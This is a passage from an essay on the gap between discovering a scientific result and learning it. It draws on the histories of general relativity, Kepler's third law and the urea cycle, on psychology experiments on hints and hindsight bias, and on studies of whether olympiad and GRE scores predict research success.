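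Krebs's work on the urea cycle took about nine months, divided fairly evenly between searching for a substance that affected urea production and forming the concept of a cycle. The question was already old, and it had to have an answer because livers make urea. Krebs could also test an idea in a day, while Einstein had to wait for an eclipse to test general relativity. Biochemistry students now typically learn about the urea cycle in a single lecture.

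### What finished accounts leave out

Einstein began simplifying the story of his discovery in the first of his November 1915 papers. Janssen and Renn show that he had both a mathematical and a physical route to his new equations, and that he presented the simpler, mathematical one. Later in life he insisted that only a formal mathematical principle could have led him to them, a claim Janssen and Renn call highly misleading. His first complete exposition, in May 1916, left out the discarded attempts of the previous autumn. Norton tells his students that the simple path he uses to teach them the theory is not the one Einstein took. In a *Book Review* (2008) of the four-volume study of the notebook, a physicist wrote that the real process "bears no resemblance" to the way modern textbooks present the theory.

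Medawar complained mainly about the order in which scientific papers present their material. The standard paper reports the observations first and discusses their meaning at the end, as though the scientist had collected facts with an open mind and only then wondered what they meant. Medawar wanted the discussion to come first, because scientists begin with an expectation that determines which observations seem worth making. Krebs's published results, for example, make sense as a series only to someone who knows what he hoped to find.

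Textbooks also hide changes in the questions scientists ask. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn argued that after each revolution scientists rewrite their textbooks so that earlier researchers seem to have been working on today's problems. One of his examples is Newton, who credited Galileo with discovering that the constant force of gravity produces a motion proportional to the square of the time. Galileo had found the motion but had not explained it by a force, so a reader of Newton would not learn that someone first had to think of asking about forces.

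Polished mathematics often leaves out where its definitions came from. The main example in the philosopher Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) is Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, in which the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has twice as many of each, which gives 4. Mathematicians had to decide whether the hollow cube refuted the formula or was not the sort of solid they had meant. A modern textbook opens with a definition that excludes such cases and then proves the theorem, so students can follow every line without learning that the definition came from dealing with those cases.

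These omissions are a large part of why learning is fast. A student of relativity would gain little from spending two years on the *Entwurf* equations. But the omissions also make finished accounts poor evidence of how hard a result was to find, especially because people who know an answer tend to overrate how obvious it was.

### Correct theories that convinced few people

Publishing a correct account does not ensure that people learn it. Copernicus published his Sun-centred astronomy in 1543, and in 1619 Kepler wrote that the Earth's motion was still new to most scholars and absurd to many. Scholars had the exposition but no authority to tell them it was right.

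The evidence may also not show at first which theory is better. Before Einstein, the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz explained why experiments could not detect the ether, the invisible medium thought to carry light. He proposed that objects shrink slightly as they move through it. Djajadikerta notes in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that Lorentz's theory and special relativity initially accounted for the known data about equally well. Einstein's theory gained ground because it led to further results, such as the equivalence of mass and energy.

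Today's students don't face this uncertainty, because their teachers have already chosen between Lorentz's theory and Einstein's, and between Einstein's gravitational field equations of 1913 and those of 1915. The time from a discovery to its general acceptance therefore counts partly as time spent checking the result, even though the whole community does this checking and not just the discoverer.

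### Was the delay only a wait for ingredients?

Several people often make the same discovery independently at about the same time. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that such multiple discoveries are the normal pattern in science, and that many apparently single ones would have been multiple if other researchers had not heard the news and stopped. If he is right, researchers were waiting for data, instruments or mathematics for much of the time before a discovery, and several people could have taken the last step.

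The three cases support this only in part. Kepler needed Brahe's observations to establish his law. Krebs published his second cycle, the citric acid cycle by which cells extract energy from food, in 1937, months after a paper by Carl Martius and Franz Knoop supplied several of its steps. But the mathematics for general relativity had been in print for eleven years when Grossmann went to the library, and biochemists had known since 1904, 27 years before Krebs started, that the liver splits arginine into urea and ornithine. In these two cases the ingredients were available, but nobody had recognized that they belonged together.

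Multiple discoveries don't prove that the last step was easy, because when enough people are searching, coincidences are common even if each person's chance is tiny. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded men reaching into a tree with a thousand apples, each grabbing one at random. On average, about 632 apples would be picked, and 264 of those would be grabbed by more than one man. So 42% of the "discoveries" would be multiple, although each man had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding any given apple.

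Einstein also had a rival in the mathematician David Hilbert, who presented his own field equations on 20 November 1915, five days before Einstein's final paper. Historians later found the printer's proofs of Hilbert's article, which were still closer in important ways to Einstein's 1913 *Entwurf* theory. Hilbert had heard Einstein lecture on that theory for a week that summer. Given the question and most of the concepts, one of the best mathematicians alive came close within five months to a theory that had taken Einstein eight years. This is about the closest thing in the historical record to a measurement of how much time exposition saves. But Hilbert also adopted Einstein's mistaken argument that equations of the correct kind were impossible.

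### Why the cases give no single ratio

The size of the gap depends heavily on when counting starts. For each discovery, the table shows a long count that starts with the first serious work on the problem and a short count that starts at a late turning point.

| Result | Long count | Short count | Learning it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| General relativity | 8 years, from the equivalence idea | under 3 months, from the collapse of the 1913 theory | one term |
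| Kepler's third law | 22 years, from the rule of 1596 | 68 days, from the first correct guess | one evening |
| Urea cycle | 9 months, from the first experiments | about 5 months, from the ornithine result | one lecture |

Calendar time is also a poor measure of effort. Neuenschwander (2016), in *The Journey Toward General Relativity*, describes Einstein's search as interrupted until 1911 and then continuous. At 2,000 hours of full-time work a year, eight years would be 16,000 hours, about 95 times the length of the MIT course. The 39 months from August 1912 would be 6,500 hours, or 39 times the length of the course, and two months in the autumn of 1915 would be about 330 hours, or twice its length. These figures don't include the hours Grossmann and Besso put in or subtract the time Einstein spent on other things.

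The choice of cases also affects how large the gap appears. Writers retell the story of general relativity because it is long and dramatic. By contrast, Einstein recalled finishing special relativity five or six weeks after the crucial idea came to him, though he had been puzzling over the problem for years. Sampling only famous struggles makes the gap look too large. Sampling only successes has the opposite effect, because it leaves out the searches that found nothing. Einstein spent much of the second half of his career looking for a theory that would unite gravity with electromagnetism. He never found one, so students have no such theory to learn and comparisons of this kind omit his search.

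Learning also takes longer as a field grows, because each new researcher has more to learn before reaching its edge. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. His *Age and Great Invention* (2010) found that, over the twentieth century, the age at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors made their major contributions rose by about six years, and the age at which they began producing important ideas rose by about eight. Astral Codex Ten's *The Low-Hanging Fruit Argument* compares researchers to foragers who have stripped the land around their camp and must walk further every day to find food. Older researchers may also make more of the recognised discoveries because they control laboratories and collect the credit. The post guesses, without testing it, that the growing amount to learn accounts for three quarters of the trend and such politics for one quarter.

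Longer training adds to the time that both the learner and the discoverer spend. If both need ten years of education, and the discoverer then spends eight years on a problem that the learner masters in a four-month term, the discoverer's total time is less than twice the learner's. Excluding education, the discoverer takes about 24 times as long in calendar time. The first comparison is useful to someone deciding whether to train for a field, and the second to someone already trained who is deciding whether to look for a new result or read about an old one.

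## Experiments on people given a puzzle with and without help

Einstein's work from 1912 to 1915 can't be repeated to see how much a hint would have helped, but psychologists can run a similar test on a small scale by giving the same puzzle to two groups of people and helping only one. If chance decides who gets the help, the difference in success between the groups measures how much the help mattered on that puzzle.

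### Kepler's data without the labels

Qin and Simon (1990), in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, gave 14 people numerical data and asked them to find a law that summarised it. The numbers were the planets' distances from the Sun and their orbital periods, equivalent to the data behind Kepler's third law, but the participants didn't know this and the labels didn't reveal it. Four of the 14 found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. This is a rediscovery test, in which a person or machine has to find a known result that the testers have withheld.

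Qin and Simon concluded that people of ordinary intelligence, by which they meant enough to do well at a good university, could rediscover the law under conditions "rather similar" to Kepler's. They tape-recorded the participants at work and found only the kinds of thinking that people use on any problem, with no special creative process. The participants mostly searched among possible formulas, using rules of thumb like those in BACON, the discovery program that Simon had helped develop.

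BACON's main rules are simple. If two columns of numbers rise together, it divides one by the other. If one rises while the other falls, it multiplies them. It stops when a column stays constant. The table applies these rules to four planets, with distance (D) and period (P) in Earth units.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
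| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

The law can be found in three steps. Distance (D) and period (P) rise together, so the first step is to divide D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so the second step is to multiply them, which gives D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the third step is to multiply those, which gives D³/P². This equals 1 in every row.

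Kepler worked under much harder conditions than Qin and Simon's participants, who were given the right pair of quantities. That left only 11 of the 726 candidate laws and supplied about six of the 9.5 bits needed to identify one. Their numbers were also ready to use, whereas Kepler's had taken years of work. By asking participants to find a law, the experimenters also implied that one existed, so a participant who made an arithmetic mistake, as Kepler did, would still have had good reason to keep looking.

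Chalmers and his colleagues' complaint about BACON applies here too, because Qin and Simon prepared the columns for people just as BACON's makers had for the program. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than Qin and Simon drew. Once somebody has chosen the quantities and measured them well, a fair number of educated people can find the formula, though most of the 14 participants failed.

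### Genes that switch other genes off

*Scientific Reasoning Strategies in a Simulated Molecular Genetics Environment* (Dunbar, 1989) reports an experiment in which participants had to do more of a discoverer's work. It was based on a real discovery about the bacterium *E. coli*, which makes the enzymes that break down lactose, the sugar in milk, only when lactose is present. Jacques Monod and François Jacob worked out that regulator genes keep the enzyme genes switched off until lactose arrives, and they won a Nobel Prize in 1965.

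Dunbar recruited twenty undergraduates who had taken one introductory biology course. They learned basic genetics and practised running simulated experiments on a computer, where they could set the amount of sugar, remove genes, and see how much enzyme the bacteria produced. In the training example, a controller gene switched other genes on. The students then got a new set of genes, with three possible controllers called I, O and P, and had up to ninety minutes to discover how the enzyme genes were controlled. Here, I and O kept the enzyme genes off, and P did nothing.

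All twenty students first assumed that one or more of the three genes switched enzyme production on. Most removed the genes one at a time, expecting production to stop. Instead, removing I or O made the bacteria produce large amounts of enzyme. Five students worked out that the genes were inhibitors. Only two of the five also found that O had to be on the same chromosome as the enzyme genes and proposed a mechanism to explain it.

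Successful and unsuccessful students differed in how they reacted to the unexpected results. They did not differ significantly in how long they worked or how many experiments they ran, and the whole group averaged 60 minutes and 16 experiments. Six students kept looking for an activator and changed their rules about what would count as evidence for one. Others tried variations to find a result that would show activation. A third group tried to explain the unexpected results, and only students in this group found the answer. Choosing a new question was therefore part of solving the puzzle, even though Dunbar had supplied the original one.

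In a second study, the simulation did contain an activator. Once participants had found it, they turned to the remaining odd results and also discovered the inhibition. This suggests that the goal of finding an activator had been blocking other ideas. Dunbar published the work at greater length in *Concept Discovery in a Scientific Domain* (1993).

The training taught the students the techniques they needed, but it also gave them the idea of activation, which was correct for the first set of genes and misled all twenty students about the second.

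### A story and a hint to use it

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, ran a series of experiments that, unlike the previous two, included a comparison group that got help. They used a puzzle devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. One good solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they add up only where they meet. Few people think of this. In Duncker's own study, 2 of 42 did, and both needed prompting.

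Some of Gick and Holyoak's participants first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined so that small groups can pass safely but a large force would set off the explosives. The general splits his army into small groups and sends them down different roads so that they arrive together. The table shows how many participants then proposed the converging-rays solution, in full or in part.

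| What participants had | Proposed the solution |
|---|---|
| No story | 8% of 50 |
| Fortress story among three memorised stories, no hint | 20% of 15 |
| Fortress story alone, no hint | 41% of 17 |
| Fortress story alone, with a hint to use it | 76% of 47 |
| Fortress story among three memorised stories, with a hint | 92% of 12 |

The rows come from three separate experiments, and some of the groups are very small. But the effect of the hint also appears within a single experiment. Gick and Holyoak had 27 students memorise three stories, supposedly as a test of recall, and then gave them the doctor's problem. They told 12 of the students that one of the stories might help, and 11 of those solved it. Of the other 15, 3 solved it, and probably only one of those had noticed the connection. The two groups remembered the fortress story equally well.

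The hint conveyed at most one bit of information, since a "yes" to the question "Are the stories any use here?" would have told the students as much. It didn't identify the useful story or explain how to apply it. Most of the students had everything else they needed but didn't think of using it.

How well the story matches the problem also matters. Gick and Holyoak wrote another version in which the general divides his army in the same way, but to put on a parade that the whole country can see. With a hint, 49% of those who read this version proposed the converging rays, compared with 76% of those who read the fortress story.

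Reading the general's solution also helped more than inventing it. In another experiment, 45 students read only the general's problem and suggested their own solutions before trying the doctor's problem. Of the 22 who thought of dividing the army, 41% then proposed the converging rays, even though they had a hint to use the first problem. Gick and Holyoak suggest that these students mixed this idea in with their other proposals (they made three on average) and often left it incomplete. The written story presented the idea alone and in full, as polished exposition normally does.

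But the story also narrowed people's thinking. Participants without it proposed an average of 2.12 other solutions, compared with 1.17 for those who had read about the fortress. Proposals to protect the healthy tissue or make it less sensitive came from 28% of the first group and 2% of the second. This did no harm here, because the story pointed to a good solution. In an earlier experiment, Gick and Holyoak gave ten people a story in which the general digs a tunnel, and eight of them suggested an operation, which the problem rules out. (So did half of those with no story.)

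Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, put the usual solution rates at about 10% with no story, 30% with a story and 75% after a hint. The difference between the first two rates suggests that perhaps one person in five notices the analogy unaided. Even that may be too high, because the story and the problem came one after the other in a single session, so participants might have guessed that they were related. Holyoak and Koh cite a 1986 experiment in which Spencer and Weisberg separated the two by a delay or a change of setting and found no benefit from the story.

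People do much better when the two problems look alike. Holyoak and Koh recruited 21 psychology students who had met the radiation problem and its solution in their textbook and in class. Three to seven days later, the students got a new problem about using a laser to mend the filament of a sealed light bulb without breaking the glass. Lasers are much more like X-rays than armies are. Without any hint, 81% of the students thought of using several weak lasers, compared with one of ten students whose courses used other textbooks.

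Holyoak and Koh then gave both groups the radiation problem itself. Of the students who had studied the answer, 86% produced it, compared with 10% of the others. Gick and Holyoak's experiments measured the value of partial help, because nobody in them learned the answer to the target problem in advance. Holyoak and Koh's comparison is closer to the gap between discovering a result and learning it, because one group had been taught the answer and the other had to find it. Teaching still failed for 14% of the students who had studied the answer, even though it fits in one sentence.

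### Children and the hook

The gap can be very wide for young children, even on tasks well within their physical abilities. *Making tools isn't child's play* (Beck, Apperly and colleagues, 2011) describes a task in which a small bucket with a handle and a sticker inside sits at the bottom of a narrow tube. The child can lift it out by bending the end of a straight pipe cleaner into a hook. Children aged four to seven chose a ready-made hook when offered one. But three- to five-year-olds consistently failed to make one, and children did as well as adults only from about the age of eight.

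*Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans* (Laumer, Call and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 5% of children under five and half of eight-year-olds solve a task that requires bending a pipe cleaner into a hook without help. Almost all the children who fail can do it after watching an adult bend a hook, even if the adult doesn't show them how to use it. They already know how to bend a pipe cleaner and can tell that a hook would work, but they don't think of making one. Psychologists call the difference between what children can invent and what they can copy the innovation gap. The gap is a poor measure of general intelligence, since two of the five orangutans tested invented the hook by themselves.

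*Children's limited tooling ability in a novel concurrent tool use task* (Colbourne, Auersperg and Beck, 2024) reviews many attempts to make the hook task easier. Researchers let children practise bending pipe cleaners, gave them time to explore the materials, and prompted them to change strategy, but none of this helped. Children in South Africa, Australia and the Congo had the same difficulty. But seeing a finished hook often helps older children. The University of Birmingham reports a 2017 study by Whalley, Cutting and Beck in which children aged four to seven were significantly more likely to make a hook if they had first used a ready-made one.

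Colbourne and colleagues suspected that the hard part was imagining how objects could fit together in an arrangement that did not exist yet. They tested this with a puzzle box that needed no tool-making. To get a ball out, the child had to hold a gate open with a wooden rod in one hand while pushing a straw through another hole with the other. None of the 33 five-year-olds found this solution. Neither did about two thirds of the seven-year-olds or more than half of the nine-year-olds. (With only 33 children, a result of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%.)

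After the test, the researchers demonstrated the solution to children who had failed. All 18 nine-year-olds in this group could then do it by themselves, but of 32 five-year-olds, 8 needed a further hint and 13 needed an adult to help them hold or move a tool. The older children had only had trouble finding the idea, while many of the younger ones also had trouble carrying it out, even after seeing it done.

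Starting with an easier version of the box also helped. Its gate stayed open, so the child could use the tools one after the other. Of the children who tried it first, 35% went on to solve the harder, two-handed version, compared with 15% of those who started with that version. Ran-Milo and colleagues' language model also did better on hard puzzles when its training included easy ones.

In a more recent experiment, *It's not who you know*, Rawlings, Flynn and Kendal (2026) gave the hook task to 256 English children aged seven to eleven, and 82% got the bucket out within three minutes. Of these 210 children, 60 dragged it up the tube without bending a hook and ten used other methods. The remaining 140, or 55% of the whole sample, made a hook. Their average age was a little over nine, which roughly fits the estimate by Colbourne and colleagues, based on earlier studies, that half of children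 can make the hook at nine and a half. The 82% figure makes the gap look smaller because it includes children who succeeded without a hook, some of them by a method the experimenters didn't have in mind.

### Why known answers look easy

People who know the answer to a puzzle tend to underestimate how hard it is to find. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) defines hindsight bias as the belief that an event was more predictable than it seemed before it happened. One cause is that people mistake an outcome that is easy to understand for one that was easy to foresee. In the closely related curse of knowledge, people who have some information find it hard to predict what someone without it will do.

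Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, measured how having the answer to a puzzle affects people's guesses about how many others will solve it. They used pairs of nearly identical pictures. In one pair, only one picture included a helicopter's shadow. The pictures alternated on a screen with a white flash between them, which makes such changes hard to see. The 66 participants guessed what percentage of their uninformed classmates would spot the difference, and earned up to $10 for an accurate guess. The true figure was 20%. Participants who did not have the answer guessed 30% on average, and those who did guessed 58%.

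For one pair of pictures, participants could give up 50 cents to learn the answer before guessing. Nineteen of the 66 did so. Their average guess was 55%, and none of them earned anything from it. Those who kept the money guessed 35% and earned an average of $1.49. Those who paid evidently thought that knowing the answer would help them judge how hard it was to find.

People who found the answer unaided also underestimated the difficulty. Thirteen participants who spotted a difference for themselves guessed that 63% of their classmates would too. Those who had looked and failed guessed 22%, which was almost exactly right. The group is small, and people who spot a change quickly have some reason to think it easy, but the result suggests that a discoverer's own account can understate the difficulty as much as a reader's does.

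Hom and Ciaramitaro (2001), in *GTIDHNIHS* (an anagram of "hindsight"), found that working on a problem did make a difference. Participants who were given the solutions to anagrams judged them easier than did participants who had worked on them. The two findings are compatible, because people working on a set of anagrams usually get stuck on some, while the thirteen people in Loewenstein and colleagues' study had all succeeded.

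The bias has limits, and some of the evidence for it is weak:

- In another of Loewenstein and colleagues' experiments, participants predicted how long someone would take to solve a puzzle. The average time was 422 seconds, counting failures as ten minutes. People who knew the solution guessed 216 seconds and people who didn't guessed 281, so both groups were far too low. The informed group earned less, but the difference was only marginally significant.
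- Feedback reduces the mistake. In a third experiment, participants could choose whether to receive the earnings of an informed or an uninformed guesser. The share who chose an informed one, at a cost of ten cents, fell from 34% to 19% over the last three rounds, during which they learned the true success rate after each choice.
- The type of problem matters. The answer to a trivia question often helps people predict how many others will know it, because a surprising answer is a sign that few will. Ash and Wiley (2008), in *Hindsight Bias in Insight and Mathematical Problem Solving*, also found different patterns of bias for mathematics problems and for puzzles that depend on a sudden insight.

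The bias matters for any estimate of the gap, because the people who judge how hard a discovery was nearly always know the answer. Counting how many capable people tried and failed would give a fairer estimate.

### Puzzles that are sure to have a solution

All of these puzzles had a solution, and participants could usually assume so. Ash and Wiley told theirs that every problem was solvable and that "impossible" would count as a wrong answer. Some of Gick and Holyoak's participants who were given no story asked whether the doctor's problem really had a solution. An experimenter can answer that question, but when Einstein looked for a theory uniting gravity with electromagnetism, nobody could have told him whether one existed.

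Gick and Holyoak also knew which help to give. They could write the fortress story only because they already had the solution to the doctor's problem. A researcher has read thousands of papers, any of which might contain a useful analogy, and nobody can say which. The difference between 20% and 92% therefore shows how valuable a reliable hint would be, but not that researchers can get one.

Gick and Holyoak's scoring also made success easier. They asked participants to write down every idea they considered, and gave credit for the right solution even if the participant had later rejected it. The experiments therefore measure how often people think of the right answer, but not how hard it is to recognise that it is right. Under this scoring, Einstein would have succeeded when he wrote nearly correct equations in his notebook, about three years before he published them.

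If one unaided person has an 8% chance of thinking of the converging rays, there is an 81% chance that at least one of twenty people working separately will. That is slightly better than one person's chance with the story and the hint. But in a community of researchers, the other nineteen also have ideas, and someone has to find out which idea is correct. Adding people can make up for a lack of hints when checking is quick and reliable, but the right idea may go unrecognised when checking is slow.

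Another problem is that participants had only minutes, or ninety minutes at most, so a low success rate could mean either that a puzzle needs another hour or that most people would never solve it. Kepler, by contrast, returned to the relation between distance and period after more than twenty years, with better data. Gick and Holyoak tested whether a break would help by interrupting ten people with an unrelated story. None of the nine who had not yet solved the problem did so afterwards. But a short break in a laboratory is a poor substitute for months spent on other work, during which a researcher may learn new methods or hear about new results.

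Comparisons between groups also do not show whether the best learners are the best discoverers. All twenty of Dunbar's students showed on practice problems that they understood the concepts and techniques, but fifteen failed to discover how the new genes worked.

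## Whether success with known material predicts discovery in people

Universities choose research students largely by how well they have done on problems that somebody has already solved. This makes sense only if people who do well on such problems are also more likely to make discoveries. Researchers have checked this by comparing people's early test scores with the papers and patents they later produced and the prizes they won.

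### Olympiad scores and later research

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which secondary-school pupils try to solve six problems, worth seven points each. It is a kind of rediscovery test, because the organisers choose the problems and the contestants know that these can be solved in a few hours.

Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000 and counted their mathematics papers and citations up to 2015. The average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11 points. Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6% more papers, 4.3% more citations and a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning a mathematics PhD. Over 11 points, that compounds to about a third more papers and 59% more citations. Points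 on the harder problems predicted later achievements better than points on the easier ones.

Part of this difference comes from career choice, because only about 22% of the contestants took a PhD in mathematics and high scorers were more likely to do so. Agarwal and Gaule therefore also compared people who all had mathematics PhDs. Among them, Olympiad medallists wrote more papers and were cited more than other graduates, including those from the top ten universities. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely as those top-ten graduates to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, but this ratio is very uncertain because only about nine contestants (0.2%) won one. The Fields Medal is also limited to mathematicians aged 40 or under, which favours people who start early.

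Opportunity matters too. Contestants from low-income countries later wrote 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. Both differences are about as large as those associated with a 13-point difference in test scores.

In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) started with about 2,100 people who had won major science prizes between 2010 and 2023, and found that 107 of them had taken part in an international olympiad in mathematics, physics, chemistry, informatics or biology. One in 56 gold medallists in mathematics had won such a prize, compared with one in 862 graduates of Caltech, the most successful of the universities they examined. In a revised version, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2025) put the figure for gold medallists at 3 in 100. Agarwal and Gaule have an interest in the result because they are affiliated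 with the Global Talent Fund, a nonprofit that runs training for gifted pupils.

A high olympiad score is therefore a good sign, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that someone won't make discoveries. About 87% of the mathematics prizes went to people who had never competed in the mathematical olympiad, though some of them grew up before it was popular. The mathematician Goro Shimura, quoted in *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and "Genius"*, considered olympiad problems artificial and thought young people serious about mathematics would lose nothing by ignoring the contest.

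The subject also makes a large difference. Contestants from the mathematical olympiad won 82% of the prizes that went to olympiad contestants. Agarwal and colleagues found one winner from the chemistry olympiad and none from the biology olympiad. The biology contest's start in 1990 may be part of the reason, because prizes often come late in a career, but informatics contestants won ten prizes and their contest began only a year earlier. Solving a stated problem may be a larger part of research in mathematics and computing than in biology.

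### Children with exceptional test scores

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed American children who did unusually well on tests designed for older pupils. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) covers 1,650 people who were in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning at age 13. About four decades later, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, and the group had published 7,572 refereed articles and obtained 681 patents.

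Children with even higher scores have also done well. Vanderbilt University (2014) reported that 44% of about 320 people from the top 0.01% had a doctoral degree at 38, compared with 2% of the general population. Medical Xpress (2016) described a separate group of 259 people with similar scores, of whom 37% had doctorates and 9% had at least one patent by age 40.

These figures are less informative than the olympiad study. The Vanderbilt count of doctorates includes degrees in medicine and law, which don't require discovery. These children also differ from the general population in schooling and family background, not only in test scores, whereas Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants with one another.

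### How selection hides a correlation

Some studies of university students have found no connection between test scores and research output. Many American graduate schools have used the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a standardised test, to choose students. In *The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School*, Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues (2017) studied 683 students who had entered Vanderbilt's biomedical programme. GRE scores predicted first-semester grades to some extent. But among the 271 students with publication data, quantitative scores explained none of the variation in how many first-author papers they had written.

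In *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, Hall, O'Connell and Cook (2017) got a similar result for 280 students at the University of North Carolina. Test scores, undergraduate grades and months of earlier research experience did not differ between students who published a lot and those who published little, but the ratings in their letters of recommendation did. On a scale where 1 is best, students with three or more first-author papers had an average rating of 1.60, compared with 1.93 for students who had only been co-authors. Most of the letters came from people who had supervised the student's earlier research.

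These studies include only students whom the university had already selected, partly by their GRE scores, and this can hide a real connection between the scores and discovery. So they don't show that the GRE measures learning and has nothing to do with discovery.

Suppose 25 people apply to a programme, one for each combination of a test score from 1 to 5 and a persistence rating from 1 to 5. Each would write a number of papers equal to the sum of the two, so someone with a 4 and a 3 would write seven. The table shows the correlation between test scores and papers that a researcher would find in different groups of these applicants. A correlation of 1 means scores and papers rise together in a straight line, and 0 means there is no straight-line trend.

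| Group studied | People | Correlation of score with papers | Extra papers per test point |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 25 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Test score of 4 or 5 | 10 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Score and persistence add up to 8 or 9 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

In the second row, the university selects by test score alone. Each test point still adds one paper, but the scores of those selected are so close together that differences in persistence affect their output much more. Statisticians call this range restriction.

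In the third row, the university admits everyone whose two numbers add up to at least 8, but the one applicant with full marks on both goes to a more famous university. Anyone who gets in with a test score of 3 must have a 5 for persistence, while someone with a test score of 5 may have only a 3. The low scorers' persistence makes up for most of their disadvantage, so the test looks almost useless. This is collider bias, which arises when researchers study only people selected on a combination of the things they want to compare.

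In *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, Weissman (2019) found both problems in a study that had concluded the GRE does not help predict who completes a physics PhD. According to *Methods of Causal Inference in Physics Education Research* (2021), the range of quantitative GRE scores is more than twice as wide among all test-takers interested in graduate physics as among those who enrol.

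Range restriction shrinks a correlation but does not reduce it to zero. With only 271 students, though, a true correlation as high as about 0.15 could easily have produced the Vanderbilt result. If scores varied twice as much among all applicants as among these students, a correlation of 0.15 would become about 0.29 for all applicants.

Studying students whom a university admitted without looking at their scores avoids most of this trouble. Sealy, Saunders and colleagues (2019), in *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability*, did this with a Vanderbilt programme whose students' scores ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile, and still found no association between scores and success. But the sample was only 28 people, according to *Performance measures of racially underrepresented Ph.D. students in biomedical sciences*, and in a group that small a correlation has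 to reach about 0.37 to be statistically significant.

Older American data suggest that knowledge of a subject predicts success in research, but less well than it predicts grades. Pooled across many studies and corrected for range restriction, scores on the GRE's subject tests correlated 0.41 with graduate grades, 0.21 with research output and 0.24 with citations. If scores and outcomes follow bell curves, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen students will get better grades 63% of the time and produce more research 57% of the time. Most of the figures on research come from a single study of fellowship applicants published in 1966. Paper counts are also a noisy measure of discovery, which lowers the correlation.

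Feldon and Litson (2023), in *The Predictive Validity of the GRE Across Graduate Outcomes*, combined 208 studies and found that GRE scores explained 2.25% of the variation in outcomes of all kinds, a correlation of 0.15. Scores explained 4% of the variation in overall grades, a correlation of 0.20.

The letters of recommendation may have been better predictors at North Carolina because supervisors learn something from a student's research experience that tests don't measure. But the comparison may understate the GRE's predictive value, since the university may have selected more strictly on scores than on letters.

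### Whether teaching gets in the way of discovery

Even a strong correlation between scores on known material and success in research would not show whether teaching people known results helps them find new ones. The psychologist Jean Piaget argued that teaching a child something too early prevents the child from inventing it and so from understanding it completely.

Klahr and Nigam (2004), in *The Equivalence of Learning Paths in Early Science Instruction*, tested a version of this idea with 112 children aged about eight to ten. The children had to find out what affects how far a ball rolls after leaving a ramp. They could change the ramp's steepness, length and surface and the type of ball. A sound experiment changes only one of these at a time, which most of the children didn't know at first.

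An instructor showed half of the children good and bad experiments and explained the difference. The other half designed experiments themselves, with no feedback. Afterwards, 40 of the 52 children who were taught the method (77%) designed at least three sound experiments out of four, compared with 12 of the 52 who were left to discover it (23%). These figures exclude eight children who already knew the method.

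A week later, the children looked for faults in two science-fair posters by older pupils. Those who had mastered the method through teaching made an average of 12.5 valid criticisms, and those who had discovered it made 13.8, a difference that could be due to chance. Children who had not mastered it averaged eight or nine in both groups. The 12 children who discovered the method were probably abler than average to begin with, yet the much larger group who had mastered it through teaching nearly matched them.

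A critic writing in *Direct Instruction rocks*, published by the American Physical Society, objected that "discovery learning" in this experiment meant almost no guidance from a teacher. The result is therefore weak evidence about lessons in which a teacher guides pupils towards an answer.

Teachers can also combine the two approaches by letting pupils attempt a problem before explaining how to solve it. The attempts often fail, but they may show pupils what their own ideas can't explain. Across 166 comparisons in 53 studies, pupils who tried first did better on tests of understanding and of applying ideas to new problems than pupils who had the lesson first. The average advantage was 0.36 standard deviations, which puts the average pupil who tried first ahead of about 64% of those who had the lesson first. The order made no difference to how well pupils carried out standard procedures. Trying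 first also had no advantage for children about as old as Klahr and Nigam's, or for general skills such as designing an experiment.

These experiments don't support the fear that teaching makes people worse at discovery. But they don't show that it makes people better at it, because none of them measured whether pupils could find a result that nobody already knew. Criticising a poster most resembles the checking part of discovery, and the tests on new problems had known answers. In the 53 studies, both groups received the explanation, so the comparison was only about when to give polished exposition.

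### Why the correlation may not carry over to AI

A high test score is useful for predicting discovery in people because it suggests that they have qualities researchers need. Olympiad contestants, for example, have had only a few years to prepare, so those who score well probably learn quickly, reason well and keep going when they are stuck.

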